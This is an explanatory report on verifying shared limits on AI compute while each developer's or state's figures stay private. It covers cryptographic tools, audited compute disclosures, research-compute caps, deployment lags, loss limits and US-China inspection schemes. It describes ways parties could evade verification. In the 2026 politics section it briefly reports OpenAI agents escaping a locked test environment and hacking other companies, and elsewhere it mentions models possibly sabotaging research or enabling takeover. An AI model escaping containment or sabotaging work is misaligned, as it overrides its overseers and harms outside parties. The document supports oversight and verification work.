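# Verifying shared limits on AI when each developer's or state's data stays private

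## The problem: proving that a total is under a limit without showing its parts

A shared limit on AI is an agreement among several developers or states to keep their combined use of some resource below a fixed level. The resource is usually compute, the computing power used to train AI models, experiment on them and serve them to customers. For example, three developers might agree to use no more than 100 units of compute between them in a year. If developer A uses 30, B uses 25 and C uses 40, the total is 95 and they have kept the agreement. But each developer treats its own figure as a trade secret and refuses to show it to the others, so none of them can check the total, and none wants to rely on the others' word.

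Such agreements tend to limit compute because it is the most physical ingredient of AI. People can share know-how in conversation and store a trained model on a few disks, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that draw a great deal of power. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but adds that they seem fairly easy to game. Compute is also easy to measure mainly for whoever owns the machines, while an outsider starts with very little information. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, observe that the political feasibility of an international agreement on AI can hinge on whether the parties can verify it.

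### What a limit can count

The 100 units above are a shared cap, meaning one limit on the sum that nobody has divided in advance. If C needs 50 next year and A can manage with 20, they don't need to renegotiate. But because the cap is undivided, only the group can comply or fail to comply. A cannot show on its own that it has kept the agreement, and if the total comes to 104, the agreement provides no way to decide who is at fault.

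The developers could instead divide the cap into quotas of, say, 35, 25 and 40. Each would then prove that its own figure is under its quota, which is cryptographically easier because nobody has to add the figures together. But negotiating the quotas would reveal some information, since a developer that insists on 40 tells the other two roughly how big it is.

A threshold per training run limits the size of each run but not the total across runs, so a developer may do any number of runs just below the threshold. The obvious way to cheat is to split one large run into pieces that look unrelated, so the verifier (the party that checks compliance) must decide what counts as one run.

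Share caps limit the percentage of a party's own compute that may go to one purpose. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses minimum shares instead, perhaps 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes, which leaves 5% for everything else. A company can publish a percentage without revealing the size of its fleet. But because the percentage doesn't depend on fleet size, capping it doesn't limit the total. If a company at the 15% cap doubles its chips, it can double its research compute and still be at 15%.

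Finally, a deployment limit applies to models in use. It may cap the compute that serves them, or the number of AI agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own) running at once. But chips that serve customers can later be used to train a model, and even service that looks legitimate can contribute to development. AI Futures Project gives the example of an outside firm that pays to use a developer's model, generates training data with it, and sends the data back to the developer. Agents are also hard to count because one chip may run many of them, and the number depends on the size of the model and how fast each agent works, so a count of chips gives only a loose upper bound on the number of agents.

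### Three tests

Any scheme for checking these limits has to get three things right. One is coverage, which means that the accounts include all the compute that counts towards the limit. An unlisted warehouse of chips defeats the scheme even if every entry on the list is accurate. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) goes further, arguing that the way to evade almost any restriction on the inputs to AI research is to do the forbidden thing on compute that nobody effectively monitors. He says this holds even for rules that do not mention compute, such as a delay before a company may use a new model internally. This is his main reason for wanting verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), which are regular audited reports by companies on how they divide their compute.

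Another is true readings, meaning that what a party reports about the counted compute matches what happened. This fails if all the chips are on the list but C has used 60 units and written down 40, or has logged a week of research as customer service. A LessWrong post, *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls for ways to detect dishonesty about AI development from the outside. It reports on a workshop where about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profit organisations worked on verification for future international agreements.

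The remaining task is to compare the total with the cap without revealing anyone's figure. Mathematicians have largely solved this problem, even though it sounds impossible. The seemingly routine work of ensuring complete coverage and true readings is much harder.

### From chips to units

Before anyone can add up compute, the parties need a unit. The basic one is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. For a training run:

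training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations that a chip could perform each second if it never waited for data, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed which the run achieves. Take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and 40% is a plausible utilisation for a large run. So:

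10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A report can be wrong about any of these factors, and some are harder for an outsider to check than others. An inspector can count chips and, with some effort, establish how long they ran. Utilisation is harder to check because it depends on the software. An inspector who knows only the chips and the running time can assume 100% utilisation and calculate a ceiling of about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is two and a half times the real figure. The size of the model and its training data provide a cross-check. Training a standard model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is close to the real figure. But the parameter and token counts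 are among the information a developer least wants to disclose.

A cap can avoid the question of utilisation by counting chip-hours, in which case the same run comes to 21.6 million chip-hours. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the fuller web edition of the proposal for a share cap, asks each company to keep a database of all its workloads in GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip most used for AI). However, its sample entries include chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which do different amounts of computation in an hour. The usual remedy is to convert chips to H100-equivalents. If a newer chip has two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, then 4,000 of them count as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

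That conversion depends on which arithmetic the parties choose. The H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and some newer chips offer even coarser formats that the H100 lacks. If the table undervalues a party's chips, that party gets extra compute that doesn't count toward the cap. The parties would have to agree on the table before they agreed on the cap, and renegotiate the table with each generation of hardware.

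### What the parties hide, and from whom

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends letting outsiders check a narrow set of claims without seeing model weights, training and customer data, evaluation sets, or infrastructure details unrelated to those claims. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Methods need nearly as much protection. Even AI Futures Project, which wants companies to publish what they do on part of their compute, would let them withhold code that reveals a model's architecture. Customers also expect their data to stay private.

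Even the size of a developer's chip fleet can be sensitive, because competitors who see it jump by half in one quarter can infer that a large training run has begun. States have more at stake, since a list of their clusters and locations would show an adversary where to direct sabotage or an attack. If the armed forces or intelligence services use the same chips, the state may not want to disclose even what share they use.

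Who does the checking matters as much as what there is to hide. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes a developer examining a system it controls from a verifier facing a system someone else runs. The developer can examine its system freely, while the verifier sees only what the other side signals. Competing companies and rival states are both in the verifier's position, but the problem is not equally severe for both.

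Two American companies are subject to the same legal system. Their government can send in auditors, protect whistleblowers and punish false reports. AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the penalties were harsh. An auditor whom both companies trust can also look at both sets of figures and announce only whether the sum is under the cap, which keeps the figures private without cryptography. The companies fear commercial loss, and perhaps objections from a competition authority to rivals comparing their capacity.

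The United States and China have no such auditor and no court above them. An inspector from the other side may be a spy, equipment that one side supplies may contain hidden functions, and the secrets include military ones. Arms control talks have stalled over inspections before. In early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed by a single number, which was how many inspections to allow each year on each other's soil (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Moscow offered at most three, and Washington wanted seven. That summer they settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

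### Four cryptographic tools

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) raises the hope that new verification tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or firms to reveal their secrets. Four cryptographic tools appear in nearly every design.

A commitment lets a party fix a number without revealing it. C joins its figure, 40, to a long random number and puts both through a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. C then publishes the result. Nobody can work out the 40 from it, and C cannot later claim that the number was 35, because it cannot find another input that gives the same result. The random number stops the others from finding the figure by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matches.

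A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover (the party whose compliance is in question) convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This suits quotas well, because C can prove, without opening its seal, that the number under it is no greater than its quota of 40.

Secure multiparty computation suits a shared cap. Parties A, B and C exchange scrambled fragments of their figures and combine them so that they learn only the result. But the result can itself reveal something about their figures. If it is the sum, 95, then A, which used 30, learns that B and C used 65 between them. With only two parties, each can subtract its own figure from the sum to get the other's, so two states would want to learn only whether their total is under the cap.

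Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its own identity, state or activity. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. The chip uses the key to sign a message, such as a report of which software it is running, and a verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The verifier can trust the signature only as far as it can trust the manufacturer and the physical protection around the key.

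Now suppose that C has used 60 units but seals the number 40. The commitment binds C to 40, and the zero-knowledge proof confirms that 40 is within the quota. The multiparty computation adds 30, 25 and 40 to get 95, which is under the cap, although the three have really used 115. The same thing happens if C truthfully reports 40 for the data centres on the list and runs the other 20 units somewhere else. The cryptography works correctly in both cases, but it can't check whether the number C enters covers everything C has used.

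Cryptography alone can provide the private total, but it cannot ensure coverage or true readings. Attestation helps a little with true readings, but it relies on tamper-resistant hardware, and an undeclared chip sends no messages to check. Commitments also preserve a false report as lasting evidence. An inspector still has to find the missing 20 units, but if that happens a year later, C cannot pretend to have reported them.

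### The politics of 2026

Much of the pressure for such checks has come from inside the companies. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the United States government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would gain if all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. A verifiable limit is one way out, because each party can then make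 its own restraint conditional on the others'.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slowing AI progress in three steps (Amodei, 2026). The first is to place outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company. The second is to set common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and the third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei regards the evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace, so his approach relies on trusted people with inside access. He also warned that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

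That support did not come. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) notes in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Amodei himself concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

On 29 September Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on advanced models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. None of the layers limits how much compute a company may use, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026)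 discusses that phrase together with an instruction to the companies to police themselves.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap to the pressure to keep up in the AI race. As Parekh (2026) summarizes it in *AI*, the pacing principle would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. These rules would apply to each company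 separately, and none would limit a total across companies.

As of early December 2026, no binding limit on the combined compute of several developers or states appears to exist, and experts disagree about how far preparations have come. Leicht wrote in mid-November that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it. On the same day, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. They may both be right, because existing methods allow an auditor to check a single company's records but do not yet allow three companies, or two hostile states, to prove a combined total.

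## Company reports on compute use and a proposed cap on research compute

The most detailed plan for opening a single company's records to an auditor comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals about AI. Lifland made the general case for VCAD on 10 November 2026. A week later, Dean and Larsen described how it would work and proposed a 15% cap on research compute.

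Lifland wants to slow research as well as large training runs because of what he calls a software overhang. If a rule delays only training runs, researchers keep finding better algorithms, and the company can apply them all at once when it gets permission to train. Someone may also steal the algorithms before then. Slowing research requires knowing what every chip is doing, so Lifland wants auditors to check that the compute they can see is allocated as the company claims (true readings) and that the company has no compute they cannot see (coverage).

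### From job logs to a published percentage

Dean and Larsen ask companies to keep a database of their computing workloads. Each entry records who started the job, the type of chip, the time window and the hours used. For a research job, the company also logs the code and datasets, with pointers to any further jobs or AI agents it launched. For inference (running a trained model to produce answers), the company logs the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds back into training. It also keeps the transcript unless it has promised the customer to retain no data, in which case an auditor can count the tokens but not read them.

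The company then converts the hours to a common unit, the H100-hour. One sample entry is a training job that used 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The research institute Epoch AI counts one GB200 as 2.53 H100s in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so the job comes to about 243,000 H100-hours. The same scale, which compares chips by their 8-bit speed, counts an hour on Amazon's Trainium2 chip as about two-thirds of an H100-hour.

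Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work, which makes models more capable, and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle as spare machines, downtime or new racks waiting to start. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result, and a second version in which the company has moved compute away from capabilities research:

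| Use of compute | Example disclosure | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer service that feeds back into training counts as capabilities work, so the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%.

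The company would publish such a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. A sample of that size is good at detecting large frauds but can easily miss small ones. If a tenth of the compute under that label went to capabilities research, the chance that all 30 draws would miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If only a fiftieth did, the chance is about 55%. Drawing a mislabelled project also helps only if the company describes it honestly enough for someone to recognise it as capabilities research.

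Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute use through a channel with penalties for misreporting. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53 and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers carefully if they are liable for them.

A third-party auditor then verifies the disclosure, though an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has reasons to be lenient. Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. Companies can leave compute out of the logs, misdescribe the work, or move it to outside firms. Some of this can happen without deliberate deception, because people who have to meet a target tend to choose labels that help them meet it. Dean and Larsen think additional auditing measures could limit the error to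 about 6% even when companies try hard to cheat. Auditors could compare the logs with readings from devices that measure the chips from outside.

The 6% error is an estimate for a system that has only been proposed. If it means six percentage points of the company's compute, a company that reports 15% might really be using 21%, two-fifths more research compute than the cap allows, without being detected.

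### What a 15% cap would do

The cap would be stricter than the reallocated example, which stops at 20%. Dean and Larsen hope for a year of delay, but they think that would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

A model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of the effect on speed. In this model:

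software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 15%, a reduction of more than three-quarters, and the labour stays the same. Its rate of progress would fall by about half, to (15/66)^0.45 ≈ 0.51 of the original rate. The loss would probably be larger, because AI agents now do part of the labour and run on the same capped compute.

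Other evidence suggests that compute constrains new ideas less tightly. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Among innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, but Barnett thought compute caps alone were unlikely to slow innovation much.

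### A share of a growing fleet

Under the cap, a company with 100 units of compute may use 15 of them for capabilities research. The company in the example disclosure was using 66 before the cap began. If its total compute grows fourfold in a year, to 400 units, it may use 60, and at the same growth rate its allowance passes 66 in the thirteenth month. The cap still limits research compute, since without it the company would be using 264 units at the end of that year.

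Fourfold growth in a year is realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

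Spending is a poor measure of compute. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data centre capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons for the difference, including cheaper chips, growth late in the year, and different accounting. A limit in dollars would allow more compute to developers that rent cheaper chips.

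Calculating a total from percentages requires multiplying each company's share by the size of its fleet and adding the results. VCAD reports need not reveal fleet sizes, but outsiders already estimate them. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest American developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If each had used 15% for capabilities research, together they would have used about 920,000. This is a useful rough guide, but it is much too imprecise for enforcing a cap. For Google DeepMind alone, the 90% range is 1.0 to 2.5 million, so 15% of its fleet could be between 151,000 and 382,000. Published percentages therefore let rivals estimate how much compute a company uses for research, but they don't show whether a group has kept to a total.

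It is also unclear which compute should count as a company's own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to the two developers' models. Epoch AI thinks that the compute Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. If a company with 100 units of compute could also count 25 units that a cloud company uses to serve its models, a 15% cap would allow it 18.75 units of research compute instead of 15, even though it had not moved any compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that all five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there is plenty of capacity outside any agreement among them.

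An absolute limit on research compute, unlike a cap on its share of total compute, doesn't rise as the company grows. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company may put into internal research. But the company would then have to show somebody an absolute number, and a share cap appeals to companies largely because they don't have to do this.

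### What counts as capabilities work

Both the reports and the cap depend on someone being able to tell which computing jobs are capabilities work. Suppose a team trains a model to notice mistakes in its own code. The team may want a more trustworthy model, but the training will also make the model better at programming. Dean and Larsen would count this as capabilities work, because they include anything with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, but think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use its supposedly harmless compute to advance capabilities much.

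Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, seek a definition under which restricting capabilities compute slows progress even when companies rename and rearrange their work to escape the restriction. They also want reasonable experts to agree on how the definition classifies an activity, whatever they think of that activity's usefulness. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these requirements, they point out, but they reject that definition because companies could then neither spend the freed compute on safety nor serve the public. They think outside access to the models spreads both power and knowledge about what the models can do.

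Their compromise favors overcounting, because they consider it a smaller mistake to label a harmless project as capabilities work than to miss one that advances capabilities. They also leave out activities that take little compute. If this is still too hard to judge, they suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development. An auditor would then mostly have to establish whether a job served an outside customer, which is much easier to check than the purpose of an experiment. But safety research would have to compete with capabilities research for the same 15%.

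The minimum share for published safety research, which the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026, avoids the classification problem by relying on publication instead of a definition. A definition is hard to apply because a regulator knows less than the company does and most research is probably a mixture of safety and capabilities. Under the publication rule, a company that slipped capabilities research into the allocation would pay for all of it and share the benefit with every competitor. However, a company may keep its best code and methods out of research it has to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant to its real models. The group would start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough that it would do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it if the arrangement worked. Publication looks more promising than a definition for rivals who distrust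 each other, because they can read the published work themselves. The rule does not check compute outside the allocation.

### Deployment lags

Some researchers would rather restrict which models a company may use for its research than how much compute it may use. Amodei's waiting period, known as a deployment lag, is one such rule. With a lag of, say, nine months, researchers may use only models that are at least nine months old, or no more capable than the company's models were nine months earlier. A freeze instead bars any model above a fixed level of capability from helping with AI research. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, favours blocking internal deployment over reallocating compute.

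elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a cap on research compute about as good as a lag or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, since the cap slows research at once and the lag has longer-term, structural benefits. The AI Futures Project's modelling in August similarly found that a lag permits faster progress than minimum shares at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. A lag also means the public may get a model before it starts helping to build its successor, and it postpones the point at which a model could sabotage that work.

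A lag has one large advantage for verification, which is that each company keeps or breaks it alone, so rivals never need to compute a total from their private data. But nearly all the work of VCAD remains, because an auditor must still establish that no internal job runs a forbidden model, that the company isn't getting the same help from its own public service or a competitor's, and that no chips are missing from the records.

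### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that depend on how well a model predicts text. During pretraining a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Raising that probability to one half would lower the loss to about 0.69 and the perplexity to 2. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits on perplexity and other measurements, and to hold at each limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

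He also published OpenAI's own record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses it for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which none of them had trained on. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the record gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

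Loss reflects how much developers get out of each unit of compute, which a count of chips does not. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes considers it a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from such gains. But loss misses the later stage of training, in which models learn by reinforcement (trial, error and reward) to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published his company's loss curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two of the problems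 that Anthropic raised. A limit on loss would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

Loss can also be manipulated. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, which any limit would permit. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick. Auditors would therefore have to read the training code and data, which companies guard at least as closely as their chip counts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a loss limit would be better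 than nothing, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They would like it much more if it also restrained the build-up of unused algorithms.

A loss limit, like a lag, applies to each developer separately, so there is no total to hide. Three companies could not use either one to check whether together they had stayed under 100 units.

### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

Companies have started to publish a little of this information. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measurements: how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company regards compute as one of the most verifiable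 inputs to AI research and therefore a possible way to pace AI development.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) puts safety work at about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research and development at about 12%. The proposed cap, however, applies to a share of all compute. If research took half of Anthropic's compute that week, safety work used 3% of the total and other research used 47%. If research took two-thirds, the shares were 4% and 63%. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, non-capabilities research is 4 points out of 68, also about 6%.

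Readers can't tell from the published figures how far Anthropic was from a 15% cap. The figures suggest that safety work was a small part of its research, if the company's definition of safety is reasonable. One week is also a small sample, because the division of compute can change sharply when a large training run starts or ends. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who are also to monitor these metrics, but until they do, the figures are self-reported.

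### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR has already had extensive access to Anthropic to study a related question, how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR received no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

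METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for them, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration after allowing for this.

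Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

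A reader of such a report learns more than the company alone would have disclosed. The clearest case is METR's review of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought the true value was more likely lower than higher but found it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public sentence was accurate but would still have given readers the wrong impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low,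 but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

The reader cannot repeat the reasoning. This matters because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain how to put it together. Another evaluator with the same files might have estimated 1.4. The reader has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would require neither. An estimate that could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 would also be no use for enforcing a limit of 2.

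An audit of compute shares should be more precise than an estimate of research speed, because adding up logged hours takes less judgement. But it would face the same conflict over disclosure. Project descriptions and chip-conversion ratios could help competitors, so a company with Anthropic's redaction rights might remove both and let the auditor publish only that the company had stayed under 15%. Competitors would then have to decide whether they trusted the auditor enough to limit their own research compute.

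## Proposals for a verified limit between the United States and China

No court or auditor has authority over both the United States and China, so proposals for a limit between them rely on equipment and inspectors that both governments have vetted in advance. In the main proposals, each state would first declare the AI chips it owns and the jobs it ran on them, and the other would check whether the declaration is complete and accurate.

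### Six ways to test a declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this test into four tasks. The verifier must confirm that a declared model came from the declared code and data, and that it has whatever property the agreement requires, such as having been trained with fewer than a set number of operations. It must also confirm that the declared jobs account for everything the known data centres did, and that the state has no hidden data centres or scattered chips that could do forbidden work.

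One proposal has six layers of verification. Security features inside the chips could log what each chip did. This gives the clearest view, but a state may not trust the other side's chip supplier, and some older chips might need replacing. Network taps could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared jobs. Sensors could measure power use and similar quantities to estimate how much computing took place. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence services, which can look for violations without the other state's permission.

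Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own, and that the six are largely independent. Independence matters because three layers that each miss a certain violation 30% of the time would all miss it only 2.7% of the time if they failed independently, but up to 30% of the time if they shared a weakness. Some of the layers seem to share weaknesses. The taps and the sensors would probably both need a small computing cluster that both states trust to analyse the data, and a loyal, well-vetted staff would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

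Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They do not say how many years this work would take. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation.

### Checking a training run in a jointly trusted data centre

Harack and colleagues estimate that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, even if the other side trains models across many small sites and uses AI for secret military work. Their scheme puts verification hardware in each state's data centres and adds another data centre that both states have inspected and trust to run private computations.

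The joint data centre can repeat part of a job to see whether it produces the declared result. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe this kind of partial re-running. Suppose China declares a 90-day training run on 10,000 H100-equivalents. A check could go roughly like this:

1. Every hour during the run, a device in the Chinese data centre makes a commitment to the model's current weights. China keeps the weights themselves in its own encrypted storage.
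2. When the run ends, China declares how much compute it used and makes commitments to the code and the training data.
3. The United States picks 20 of the 2,160 hours at random. China could not have known which hours to prepare.
4. China sends the weights, code and data for those hours to the joint data centre, where software checks them against the commitments.
5. The joint data centre repeats each hour of training and compares the resulting weights with the next commitment.
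6. Both states learn whether all 20 hours matched, and the joint data centre erases everything else.

Each hour of the original run took 10,000 chip-hours. A joint data centre with 1,000 chips would need ten hours to repeat one of those hours, so repeating all 20 sampled hours would take a little over eight days. If China had misdescribed a tenth of the run, the chance that all 20 draws would miss it is about 12%. If it had misdescribed a hundredth, the chance is 82%. Reducing the chance of a miss would require more draws, and therefore a bigger joint data centre or a longer check.

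Repeating a computation exactly is also hard, because AI chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. An honest rerun can therefore end with slightly different weights, and a commitment changes completely if a single digit differs. The states would have to require software that always adds in the same order, or accept results that are only close, which would make some cheating possible. Baker and colleagues list a related unsolved problem, which is how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

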